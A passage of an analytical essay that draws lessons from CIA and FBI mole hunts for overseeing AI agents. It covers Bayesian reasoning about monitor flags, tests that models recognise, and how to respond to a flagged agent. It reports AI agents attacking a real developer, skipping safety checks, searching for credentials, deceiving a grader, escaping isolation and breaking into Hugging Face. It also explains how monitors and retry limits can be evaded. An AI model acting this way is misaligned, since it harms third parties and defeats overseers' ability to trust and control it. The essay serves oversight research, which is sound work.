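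By this stage the theory's failures were also strengthening it, because each new defector whom Angleton rejected made the plot look larger. Miles, an officer who had worked on a team that tried to prove the theory, later described the effect in a memo that The Intercept published. The team told anyone who criticized the theory that they lacked the full information. Its members were impatient with doubt because they feared disaster if they failed to expose the plot in time. Miles wrote that outsiders could believe that some defectors were false, but not that almost all of them were.

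### Evidence that should change nothing

Like a monitor's flag, each of these facts has a likelihood ratio, which shows how far it should have moved the CIA. Suppose the CIA had started with a 10% suspicion that Nosenko was a plant. The percentages here are invented:

| Fact | Chance if he is a plant | Chance if he is genuine | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He exposes a real Soviet spy | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
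| He does not confess in three years | 80% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Searches find none of the moles he supposedly protects | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 0.08, which lowers the suspicion from 10% to about 0.9%. Angleton could have objected that the KGB would gladly give up a spy, train a plant never to confess and hide its moles perfectly. If he was right, and each fact was as likely from a plant as from a genuine defector, all three ratios would be 1 and the suspicion would stay at 10%.

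Such objections can justify not lowering a suspicion, but they can't justify raising it. If Angleton's staff had treated each fact as three times as likely to come from a plant as from a genuine defector, their suspicion would have reached 75%, even though Nosenko had done only what a genuine defector would do. The objections also tend to confuse what an enemy could do with what it probably would do. The KGB could sacrifice a spy in the Admiralty to make a plant convincing, but losing the spy would be a reason not to.

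An investigator can check for this error before questioning anyone. Suppose again that the suspicion is 10%, that a plant has a 20% chance of confessing and that a genuine defector never would. A confession has a 2% chance of happening and would raise the suspicion to 100%. No confession has a 98% chance and would lower it to about 8.2%. Weighted by their chances, these two levels of suspicion average exactly 10%, the level before questioning. The average always equals the starting level, so if one result of a test would increase suspicion, the other must reduce it, and an investigator who expects to be more suspicious whatever happens has made a mistake.

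Counting oddities causes a similar problem. Bagley, one of Nosenko's first CIA handlers, maintained in a 2007 book that Nosenko was a plant. According to Robarge, Bagley posed 20 questions about the case and claimed that a single "no" would discredit Nosenko. But suppose a genuine defector has a 5% chance of failing each question because of poor memory, a bad translation or an embarrassing secret. If the failures are independent, 64% of genuine defectors would fail at least one. Oddities in an AI agent's log accumulate the way false flags do.

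Language models also misread neutral evidence, which matters if an overseer uses them as investigators. In a report published in October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute investigated how Claude Mythos 5 came to attack a real software developer during a security exercise. The developer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, from which the model often inferred that the developer was an AI character in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Honest mistakes would probably have supported both conclusions, so an overseer can check whether the errors in an investigator's reports all favor the same one.

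### Deciding in advance what would clear a suspect

The simplest protection is to write down, before looking at the evidence, which results would clear the suspect and which would count against them. This requires a specific charge. Investigators could check whether Karlow was Sasha because Sasha had a history in Germany and a particular kind of name, but nobody could have shown that Karlow was not one of 30 unidentified moles.

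The people who ordered the written test must also accept its result. In 1970 Angleton's own staff reviewed Murphy's whole career and cleared him, but Angleton kept distrusting him. Bennett passed a polygraph test, but this had no effect on his dismissal. If the investigators cannot name any result that would change their minds, they should not run the test, because it can only hurt the suspect.

They should also rate each source, separating what it observed from what it inferred and what it picked up from the investigators. Golitsyn deserved a high rating on Sasha, whose file he had apparently seen. He deserved a much lower one on China, where his ideas may have come from a debriefer, and on the suspects he drew from the CIA's own files. Royden concludes that an agency should not show a defector any of its information beyond what the defector reported. Likewise, a monitor that reads an earlier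 accusation before examining an agent cannot provide independent support for that accusation.

Someone should then argue that the suspect is innocent. In December 1965 Leonard McCoy, a CIA officer with access to the Nosenko material, wrote a 31-page paper arguing that Nosenko was genuine. Murphy rejected it. McCoy went over Murphy's head to Helms in April 1967, and six months later the CIA moved Nosenko out of solitary confinement. The delay suggests that the advocate needs a direct route to someone outside the investigation who can decide the case. The advocate also needs the whole file, or the investigators can dismiss every objection as uninformed, as Miles's team did. For AI agents, a language model, preferably not the one that made the accusation, could cheaply prepare the defence in every case.

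It also helps if the people who develop a theory don't judge the suspects. In 1959 a CIA survey recommended moving investigations of employees from Angleton's staff to the Office of Security, partly to protect the staff's reputation. The agency did not follow the advice, though the Office of Security later cleared Nosenko.

### Clean records under observation

Close observation can make a suspect harder to clear. *Surveillance and Trust* (1958), by the psychologist Lloyd Strickland, describes an experiment in which people supervised two workers. Both workers produced the same amount, but the setup made each supervisor check one much more often than the other. When the supervisors could later choose whom to check, they tended to choose the worker they had already watched more, and they trusted that worker less.

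Supervisors who trust a less-watched worker more than a closely watched one are partly right. Suppose that a lazy worker always works when watched and has a 1 in 2 chance of working on each unwatched day. If a supervisor watches someone on nine days out of ten and sees a full ten days' output, a lazy worker would have had a 1 in 2 chance of producing it. If the supervisor watches on only two days, the chance is 1 in 256, so the less-watched worker has earned more trust. But the closely watched worker has done nothing to deserve less trust than at the start, and will have little chance to earn more if the supervisor keeps watching that closely.

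An AI agent that recognises when it is being tested poses the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models held back in the other runs. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

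| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
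| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have equally clean records, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because the model might have attacked if it had been easier.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

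How much a clean record is worth depends on how often the agent sees through the test. Suppose an overseer has a 10% suspicion that a model is subverted. A subverted model would attack in 60% of the runs in which it suspects nothing, and never when it recognises a test. An honest model never attacks. After 20 clean runs, the results are:

| Share of tests a subverted model recognises | Its chance of 20 clean runs | Remaining suspicion |
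| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 29% | 3% |
| 99% | 89% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

More runs help if the model's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. A subverted model that recognises tests 90% of the time would then have only a 0.2% chance of getting through 100 runs without misbehaving. But tests from the same source often share a feature that gives them away, and a model that notices it once may notice it every time, so a hundred such tests could provide little more evidence than one.

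A model's belief that it is being tested can also excuse bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed no one could get hurt. But an overseer can explain away any result by always dismissing attacks because the model knew the target was fake and good behaviour because it knew it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such attacks as important evidence, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation when they are doing real work, and a model that acts on that mistake could do real harm.

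### What could still clear an agent

Evidence can clear an agent of a specific charge more easily than of subversion in general. Agent 612, for example, copied part of a password file while repairing a billing script. One charge is that its own weights made it steal the passwords, but a hidden instruction in a customer's ticket could also explain the copying. The overseer could rerun the agent 50 times with the ticket and 50 times without it. If it copies passwords in 40 of the runs with the ticket and none of the runs without it, the ticket almost certainly triggered the copying.

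That result does not fully rule out a problem in the weights, because a model secretly trained to steal passwords whenever it sees a certain phrase would produce the same pattern. Rewording the ticket might distinguish such a trigger from an ordinary hidden instruction. The instruction should still work in different words, but the trigger may depend on the exact phrase. The overseer could also give the ticket to an unrelated model. If that model copies the passwords too, the fault is probably not specific to agent 612's weights.

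Some evidence does not depend on how the agent behaves. If a digital fingerprint of its weights matches the developer's published one, nobody has altered them since release. This rules out tampering by the organisation's own staff, for example, but not a fault from training.

Good behaviour is stronger evidence of loyalty when a subverted agent would have to give up something valuable to behave that way. Cram recounts that Goleniewski was asked whether Roger Hollis, a former head of Britain's security service MI5, had been a Soviet mole. Goleniewski listed the Soviet agents that MI5 had caught with his information, and said that a mole at the top would have let them escape. The KGB might have sacrificed one or two of them to protect Hollis, but it is less likely to have sacrificed many. An AI agent that is secretly collecting passwords can easily be polite and finish its tickets. It is much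 less likely to report a working administrator password that it alone has found, because the overseer would then change it.

The overseer can also check logs of real work from before the agent had any reason to expect an investigation. These may show that the agent passed up easy chances to do harm, which is more informative than a new test if the chances were real and the agent noticed them. The UK institute tried to make its experiments more realistic by restarting models from an edited summary of the real incident. It still excluded GPT-6 Astra from that part of the study because the model recognised the simulation too often to trust the results.

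If a model can recognise every test, more testing will not settle whether it has been subverted, so the overseer should remain as suspicious as before the tests. The overseer then has to decide what access the model can safely have at that level of suspicion, and the same decision applies to every copy of the model.

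## Investigating without fixing on the wrong suspect

Investigators who settle on the wrong suspect also help the real traitor, because they stop looking for anyone else. In the late 1990s the FBI spent years trying to prove that Brian Kelley, a loyal CIA officer, was a Russian mole. The mole was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who resumed spying while the FBI was investigating Kelley.

### Why Kelley fitted

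The FBI had good reason to look for another mole after it arrested the CIA officer Aldrich Ames in 1994, because Ames's spying did not explain every loss. The journalist Pete Earley points out that before Ames began to spy, someone had already betrayed Dmitriy Polyakov, the Soviet colonel whom Angleton took for a plant. Hanssen, an FBI agent, had betrayed him, but the FBI decided early on that the mole worked at the CIA.

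Kelley had helped expose Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow, but someone warned the Russians before the FBI could catch Bloch in the act. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley recalled that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case and that investigators eliminated all of them but him. He also lived a tenth of a mile from a park where the FBI had seen Russian agents, and a secret search of his home turned up a hand-drawn map of the park. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) accepts that he was an understandable lead suspect at first.

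The map showed Kelley's jogging routes. Hanssen lived even closer to the park, and he had known about the Bloch case too. He was not on a list of CIA employees, however, and a process of elimination can find a culprit only if the culprit is on the list. Suppose that a list has seven equally likely suspects, and that the investigators correctly clear six of them:

| Chance that the mole is on the list | Chance that the last suspect is the mole |
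| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

In February 1999 Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, suggested looking for a spy inside the bureau. He told CBS he was told that the official responsible was 99.9% sure there was none. Someone that sure would naturally think eliminating the other suspects had all but proved Kelley's guilt.

The FBI had little basis for such confidence. In 1986 it learned that the Soviets had arrested its two best KGB sources, both of whom Hanssen had betrayed. It set up a task force, which found the FBI's records too poor to show which employees had known about the two men. The task force therefore investigated none of those employees, and reported in 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

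### How the FBI treated contrary evidence

The FBI watched Kelley around the clock and tapped his phones, but found no conclusive evidence. He passed a polygraph. When an FBI agent posing as a Russian officer came to his door and offered to help him escape, Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators took both the passed polygraph and the report as signs of a brilliant spy.

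The polygraph result should have lowered the FBI's suspicion. Passing is only weak evidence of innocence, and Ames had passed two polygraphs while he was spying, but under the National Research Council's assumptions a loyal employee is about four times as likely as a spy to pass at the sensitive threshold. The officer's report of the visit should have lowered suspicion too, because an innocent officer would almost certainly report it, whereas a spy who saw through the trick might not.

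Many people at the FBI doubted the case against Kelley, but their doubts had little effect. Eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed him, according to CBS News. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that senior managers also had serious doubts but often deferred to the squad running the case. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report, written as if there were no doubts, and asked whether prosecutors could charge Kelley. Some of the managers expected the prosecutors to refuse for lack of evidence, yet the FBI had not told the prosecutors about important weaknesses in the case.

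In August 1999 investigators accused Kelley to his face. They told his family and friends that he was a Russian agent, and the CIA suspended him on full pay for about a year and a half.

### What Hanssen did in the meantime

Hanssen had stopped spying in December 1991. In the spring of 1999 he came across the mole hunt while searching the FBI's computerised case files, and within a day he knew the name of the CIA suspect, who was not the spy. The Inspector General's review concludes that he went back to spying for two reasons, this discovery and debt. Hanssen said that he wanted to warn the Russians about the investigation and so "save" the suspect.

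The FBI could have found Hanssen without much difficulty. He repeatedly searched the case files for his own name and address and for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI checked the records only after someone made an allegation. In 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash, but the supervisor dismissed it. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent caught spying in 1996, suggested that his questioners might look at Hanssen. Even so, the FBI did not open a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees in this search until it identified Hanssen in late 2000.

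David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that he would do nothing differently. He said that the leads kept pointing to the CIA, and that no one would conclude that Hanssen was a spy merely because he had hacked into a computer or paid $75,000 for work on his house. Many people in a large organisation have something odd in their past, so he has a point, but by the same standard a map and a house near a park were not much evidence against Kelley.

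The FBI solved the case by offering a large reward in Moscow for information that it hoped would convict Kelley. It pursued him for three years and paid $7 million for the KGB's file on the mole, according to Penguin Random House's *Spy*. The file included a tape of the mole speaking to his Soviet contact in 1986, and the voice was not Kelley's. Some investigators suggested that he had used a go-between, but a colleague recognised the voice as Hanssen's. Time's *The FBI Spy* adds that two fingerprints on a piece of plastic bag matched his. The voice and fingerprints could have identified anyone, whereas watching Kelley could produce evidence only about him. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001 and later cleared Kelley, who went back to work at the CIA.

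Similar mistakes had followed Golitsyn's accusations in Norway and Canada. Crime Library says suspicion in Norway fell on Ingeborg Lygren, who had been secretary to the Norwegian ambassador in Moscow. The spy was Gunvor Haavik, who had held the same job before her and was also middle-aged and unmarried. Norway arrested Lygren in 1965 and Haavik only in 1977. Checking who had held Lygren's post before her would have made Haavik a suspect too. In Canada, suspicion fell on Bennett, but the spy was Gilles Brunet.

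### Ames and the slow search

The CIA made the opposite mistake with Ames. He worked in the division that ran its Soviet spies, and in June 1985 he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the most important American sources. Within months the CIA had lost almost all its Soviet agents. The Soviets executed ten of the agents he betrayed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

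Ames gave his colleagues many reasons to worry. One supervisor in Rome recalled that Ames was drunk about three times a week. He stopped filing reports on his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the CIA did not follow up when the FBI asked for them. He bought a $540,000 house with cash on a salary of less than $70,000. Yet he never received an official reprimand in 31 years.

Ames's drinking alone would not have singled him out. A counsellor told him that his problem was minor compared with those of many others in his part of the agency, and an investigator looking at another CIA office complained that it had too many problem personalities for anyone to stand out. Unlike most of the CIA's other heavy drinkers, Ames had known about all the lost sources and had suddenly become rich.

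The CIA knew by the end of 1985 that Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who had fled to the Soviet Union, could not have caused all the losses. It waited until October 1986 to assign a team of four to investigate. The team analysed the lost cases but did not list the employees who had known about them. One official had urged his supervisor to "investigate it, not study it". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that a single junior investigator handled every lead about CIA employees from 1985 to 1991.

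In November 1989 a colleague reported Ames's new wealth. The investigator found no record of a mortgage on the house, and soon learned of three large cash transactions, but then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over, and other leads occupied the investigator afterwards. The search for the mole had followed one false lead after another:

| Began | Lead | Time it took | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
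| Mid-1980s | A mole in an office that had no access to the lost cases | More than a year | Ten suspects among 90 employees, none linked to the losses |
| December 1986 | A Marine guard who might have let the KGB into the Moscow embassy | About eight months | He had not |
| Spring 1988 | An employee who spent far more than their salary | A year | The money was a spouse's inheritance |
| June 1988 | A KGB officer who blamed the losses on careless spycraft | Two years, on and off | A KGB deception |
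| August 1990 | A defector's report of a mole recruited in the 1970s | More than a year | Unreliable |
| October 1991 | A report of a Soviet-born mole | Brief | A CIA officer had probably invented it |

Most of these leads were worth checking, but it was a mistake to let them interrupt the one inquiry that started from the losses. Ames said his money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and the employee with the inheritance may also have made that story easier to believe. A CIA officer sent to Bogotá in 1991 seemed to confirm the story, but relied on very limited information. Ames passed his second polygraph that year, and by autumn the investigators had put his case on hold.

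### Did the earlier hunt make officials reluctant?

The Senate committee blamed the CIA's weak counterintelligence partly on the reaction to Angleton's hunt, a reaction that had been especially strong in Ames's division. The CIA Inspector General agreed that counterintelligence had never recovered its legitimacy, but also said the "Angleton Syndrome" was to some extent a canard that people used to play down counterintelligence.

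The memory of Angleton cannot be the whole explanation, because the agency was willing to investigate 90 of its own employees in another office. It was slower to examine the officers who had known about the lost sources. A presidential advisory board had noticed the same reluctance in the Howard case, when nobody in the division seemed able to imagine that a colleague could be a spy. Officers also earned promotions by recruiting sources, not by questioning their colleagues' operations, and senior managers gave the search little attention or staff.

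Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy* describes a damaging search within the FBI that put hundreds of agents under suspicion over three decades. A former FBI official compared its effects to those of Angleton's hunt. The search may have made the bureau more reluctant to look for Hanssen, but it also showed that FBI officials could imagine a spy among their colleagues.

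### What caught Ames, and the swing back

In 1991 two CIA officers and two FBI agents restarted the investigation, working from the cases that had been lost. They identified 198 CIA employees who had known about those cases and chose 29 for closer attention. They admitted this was more art than science, and some went by "vibes". In contrast, the investigators in the Kelley case believed they had found their suspect by an objective and scientific process.

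Ames was on everyone's list. In August 1992 the team compared the dates of his bank deposits with those of his meetings with the Soviet diplomat in 1985 and 1986, and many matched. The FBI counted at least 14 meetings in about 14 months, so a deposit made on a random day had roughly a 1 in 15 chance of falling on the day of a meeting or the day after. The chance of three unrelated deposits all doing so was about 1 in 3,500. The comparison was a real test because a mismatch would have weakened the case against Ames. The committee noted that the necessary records had existed since 1986, but no one had asked for them.

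After Ames's arrest the CIA became much more suspicious, and unresolved polygraph results held up the careers of many employees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had wanted the CIA to investigate further when an employee in a sensitive job repeatedly appeared deceptive but admitted nothing. If the investigation settled nothing, the committee said, the CIA should be free to move the person to less sensitive work without prejudice. Even this moderate-sounding policy would leave loyal employees having to explain a result when they had nothing to confess, because the polygraph produces many false positives.

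The FBI, by contrast, rejected random polygraph tests for its employees after Ames's arrest. Some managers had proposed them, but the most senior leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. Hanssen never took a polygraph in his 25 years at the FBI, and it made the tests part of its regular checks only after catching him.

### Narrowing a list of suspects

Suppose the company with a thousand agents discovers that an outsider has used the password to its bank account. After the Ames case, the Senate committee advised starting immediately with everyone who had access, without waiting for evidence against any one person. Four hundred agents had permission to open the file containing the password, and the logs show that 12 sessions did so. The CIA took until 1991 to draw up a list of those with access, and the FBI's task force could not draw one up, but an overseer with good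 logs could do it in minutes.

The overseer should add any employees who knew the password to the list of suspects, along with anyone who could have planted instructions in text that the 12 sessions read. The list should include the monitor too, since it reads what the agents read, and the FBI's mistake was to leave itself off its own list. The overseer should also keep an entry for a culprit not yet listed, because the logs may have gaps, or an agent may have received the password in a message without opening the file.

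Each check should cover all the leading candidates. The team that caught Ames compiled a detailed chronology, searched the agency's operational records and examined finances for him alone. They were right about him, but if he had been innocent, they would have learned almost nothing about the other 28 from that work. Checking every candidate is expensive when the candidates are people, and bank record checks and interviews can alert a suspect or damage a career, but searching the logs of 12 AI agents takes little more work than searching the logs of one.

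It also helps to record which losses each candidate could have caused. In 1988 the CIA counted 16 lost sources. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more. He could not have known about the other six, so someone or something else must have caused at least those losses. One loss can also have two culprits. Ames and Hanssen both betrayed the FBI's two KGB sources, for example. So proof that one agent leaked the bank password does not clear the others.

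Before concentrating on one suspect, the overseer should set a date for someone outside the investigation to review it. Suppose the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, and a thorough search would find proof against a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of guilt falls to 17%, and most of the effort should move to other candidates. The reviewer should hear directly from any investigators who disagree with the leading theory, as eight of the people investigating Kelley did. In the Hanssen case, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that managers pressed the squad to finish but did not question its premises.

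Investigators can use each new loss to test again whether they suspect the right person. After the CIA suspended Kelley, Hanssen gave the Russians information about two FBI sources in Russian intelligence and the names of several people under investigation for espionage. If the FBI had noticed a leak of something that Kelley could not have known, it would have had strong evidence of another mole. If leaks stop after a suspension, that is weaker evidence that the suspect was guilty, because the real culprit may have become cautious. Hanssen stopped spying in 1991, just as the CIA and FBI were starting a joint hunt that he knew about.

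The overseer can set a harmless trap by giving each of the 12 agents a different fake password and seeing whether anyone uses one. An agent that recognises the trap will leave its password alone, so an unused password does not show that the agent is innocent. The overseer should also store notes on the investigation where no agent can read them, and log any attempt to find them, because few honest agents would have a reason to search for their own names in a list of suspects.

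### When the suspects are copies

When many copies of a model had the same access, it may be more useful to ask what the leaking sessions had in common than which agent is disloyal. Suppose that passwords leak from three sessions, and that each session reads a random 1% of the company's 10,000 documents. The chance that all three read a given document is one in a million, so the chance that they have even one document in common by coincidence is only about 1%. A customer's ticket that all three sessions read would be a strong suspect. Real agents do not read at random, so the overseer should also check how often sessions that leaked nothing had read the same ticket.

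Comparing the sessions cannot show whether the cause is something they all share, such as the agents' standing instructions or the model's weights. If the weights are at fault, it may be chance that one copy leaked the password and another did not. Rerunning the sessions would not single out the one that leaked, because the others would leak about as often.

The overseer can still use the reruns to test the model. If the model leaks a password in one run in 100, regardless of what else it has read, 20 reruns of a single session have only an 18% chance of showing the fault, while 20 reruns of each of the 12 sessions have a 91% chance.

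## Responding to a flagged agent

Investigations take time, and in the meantime the overseer has to decide what the flagged agent may still do. The options range from blocking a single action to halting the whole fleet:

| Response | Cost if the flag is false | What a subverted agent learns | Can the overseer undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block one action | Usually one retry | Which actions the monitor catches | Yes |
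| Ask a person | A reviewer's time and a wait for the agent | That this kind of action draws attention | Yes, except for the delay |
| Narrow its access | Tasks that need the access fail or take longer | What the overseer wants to protect | Yes |
| Isolate it from other agents | Colleagues have to work without its results | That it is probably under suspicion | Mostly, though colleagues may have moved on |
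| Remove it from the team | Nobody does its job until a replacement is ready | Nothing, if it never runs again | Only from a saved copy |
| Stop the session | The unfinished task, including any helpers' work | Nothing, if nobody resumes it | Only from a saved copy |
| Halt the fleet | All the agents' work, including urgent repairs | That something is wrong, but not which agent is the suspect | Yes, but missed deadlines stay missed |

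Agents are easier to reinstate than people. The CIA officers compensated for the harm Angleton's mole hunt did them could not get their careers back, but an overseer who saves an agent's state before stopping it can resume it from the same point. Stopping an agent partway through a job can still do damage, such as leaving a database half converted.

A severe response needs more evidence when a milder one is available. In the earlier example, stopping an honest agent cost $1,000 and a subverted one could do $1 million of damage, so stopping the agent was worthwhile above a suspicion of about 0.1%. Suppose that taking away the agent's access to passwords costs only $20 if it is honest and prevents 95% of the damage if it is subverted. That is worthwhile above a suspicion of about 0.002%. Stopping the agent as well would prevent the remaining $50,000 of damage but cost another $980 if the agent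 is honest, so it is worthwhile only above a suspicion of about 2%. Between those two levels, the overseer should remove the agent's access to passwords and let it keep working.

Deciding how much to tell the agent is harder. An honest agent needs to know why an action failed so that it can find another way, but a subverted agent learns from the same explanation what the monitor catches. Silent removal worked best in the chess study, where the removed agent had no more work to do, but an agent that keeps working usually needs an explanation.

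### Blocking an action and carrying on

When the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the run.

Without this rule, the monitor's false-positive rate of 0.4% would end most long sessions early. A session of 500 reviewed actions would have two false blocks on average. If any false block ended the session, and false blocks were independent, the chance of finishing would be 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance would be 67% for a session of 100 actions and 2% for one of 1,000. Anthropic says that under the actual rule, a false block leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way.

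If false blocks were independent, the limits should rarely stop an honest agent in a session of 500 actions. Three false blocks in a row would occur in about one in 31,000 such sessions. But an agent often responds to a false block by trying something similar, which the monitor may wrongly block for the same reason. If the monitor blocked half of all such retries, about 39% of these sessions would reach three in a row. An honest agent is also more likely to reach the limit of 20 in a longer session. A session of 5,000 reviewed actions would have 20 false blocks on average, so slightly more than half of such sessions would reach the limit even if the agent did nothing wrong.

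The rule also gives a hostile agent several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the rate for overeager actions in Anthropic's test, the agent would have a 43% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 98% chance in 20. Real attempts are not independent, since the monitor will usually block the same action again, but the explanations may help the agent choose a different one. An overseer could therefore weight blocks by seriousness, ending the session after one attempt to send passwords outside the company but tolerating several blocked attempts at ambiguous deletions.

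How an agent responds to being blocked is also evidence, though persistence does not prove hostile aims. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent's command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. In another case, an agent that couldn't log in started searching for other credentials. Both agents were apparently trying to finish their tasks.

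### Results from a suspect helper

Agents in Claude Code can hand parts of a task to helper agents, and the monitor checks both the handover and the return. It has to check the handover, which it can refuse, before the helper starts. Inside the helper's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised. When the helper finishes, the monitor reviews everything the helper did, in case it read a planted instruction. If something looks wrong, the system passes the results to the main agent with a security warning at the top.

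Discarding the results would often waste good work, because many of these flags will be false. If the helper had deleted a file, discarding its report would not restore the file and might keep the main agent from finding out about the deletion. The main agent would probably assign the task again, and the new helper could read the same planted instruction. If the main agent has both the results and the warning, it can check the doubtful part against the user's request, and the monitor will still review the main agent's riskier actions.

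A warning does less to stop false information. The monitor has no access to the output of an agent's tools, so it cannot detect whether a helper reported a wrong fact. The main agent may also ignore the warning. The chess agents often misread their detector's scores, which suggests that a warning should name the suspicious action instead of giving a general level of risk. If a false result could do serious harm, such as a wrong account number for a large payment, the overseer should hold the results until someone checks them.

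### Correcting an agent instead of removing it

Some researchers have tried to make the response proportionate to how abnormal an agent looks. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, measured the activations of each agent's model, which are the numbers inside it as it writes a reply. They averaged the activations of agents known to be working normally, and scored every reply by its distance from that average, with 0 meaning that the two point in the same direction. Their system flags an agent when the distance d exceeds 0.12, and then moves its activations part of the way back towards the average:

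correction = (d − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), up to a maximum of 1

An agent at a distance of 0.15 gets a correction of 13%, one at 0.25 gets 57%, and one at 0.35 or more gets the full correction. The agent then writes its reply again, which adds about 12% to the model's running time.

The researchers attacked teams of agents with misleading prompts, tool outputs and memories. They compared their system with two others, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, which isolate suspected agents. Teams completed 98% of tasks with correction, 83% with G-Safeguard and 78% with BlindGuard. Completion means only that the team produced a final answer, right or wrong, so accuracy is more informative:

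| Share of correct answers | No attack | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common-sense questions | 98.9% | 16.1% | 78.9% | 98.6% |
| School mathematics | 82.8% | 9.0% | 63.9% | 81.3% |
| Questions needing several steps | 62.1% | 4.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |

Isolation did the most harm on questions that needed several steps, where five specialists depended on each other and losing any one interrupted the sequence of steps.

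Part of the advantage comes from better detection, since the other two systems also flagged more honest agents and missed more attackers. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues kept their own detector and replaced correction with isolation. Completion on the multi-step questions fell from 98% to 68%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 5% to 15%. G-Safeguard produced exactly the same 68% and 15% on these questions with a different detector, so the results are less reassuring than they look. It is also surprising that accuracy recovers almost completely, since a full correction replaces the agent's activations with an average that contains no information about the question.

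Proportionate correction is still an attractive idea because it limits the harm from false flags. The detector wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless agents. At a 5% rate, a system that isolates suspects would cut off at least one honest member of a five-agent team in 23% of rounds, if the errors were independent. With proportionate correction, an honest agent just over the threshold would receive only a slight correction.

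The method needs access to a model's activations, which customers of most commercial models do not have. It also needs examples of normal work. When the researchers moved a detector from common-sense questions to tasks with tools, it flagged every harmless agent. Adding 100 examples of the new work to the original 100 made no difference, and it took 300 to reduce the false-positive rate to 7%.

A flagged agent may be an honest one that an attacker has misled. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, distinguish these agents from attackers. They tested defences after letting attackers act for one round. When they dealt only with the attackers, the misled agents kept spreading false information. After three rounds, the success rate of attacks through tools was 30% higher than with a defence against both groups, and that of attacks through memory was 11% higher.

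Zhou and colleagues' system replaces each attacker with a copy of the team member it rates least suspicious, and uses a language model to remove harmful content from the misled agents' replies. In teams running on GPT-4o-mini, attacks through tools succeeded 2.1% of the time with this system, compared with 13.1% under G-Safeguard and 67.5% with no defence. On mathematics problems the two defences did equally well. The replacement also takes over the copied agent's role and memory, so replacing a team's only specialist leaves the team with a second generalist and no specialist. Zhou and colleagues do show, however, that an overseer who removes the source of a problem must also check the agents that the source has talked to.

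### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 that meant checking more than a thousand agents. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But they all used the same internal service for installing software, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

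Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret strings without breaking in. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they set out to deceive it. Some thought that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold useful information. On July 11, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. Hundreds of others joined the attack within hours, and about 700 took part in total.

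METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive they expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the grader or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
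| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
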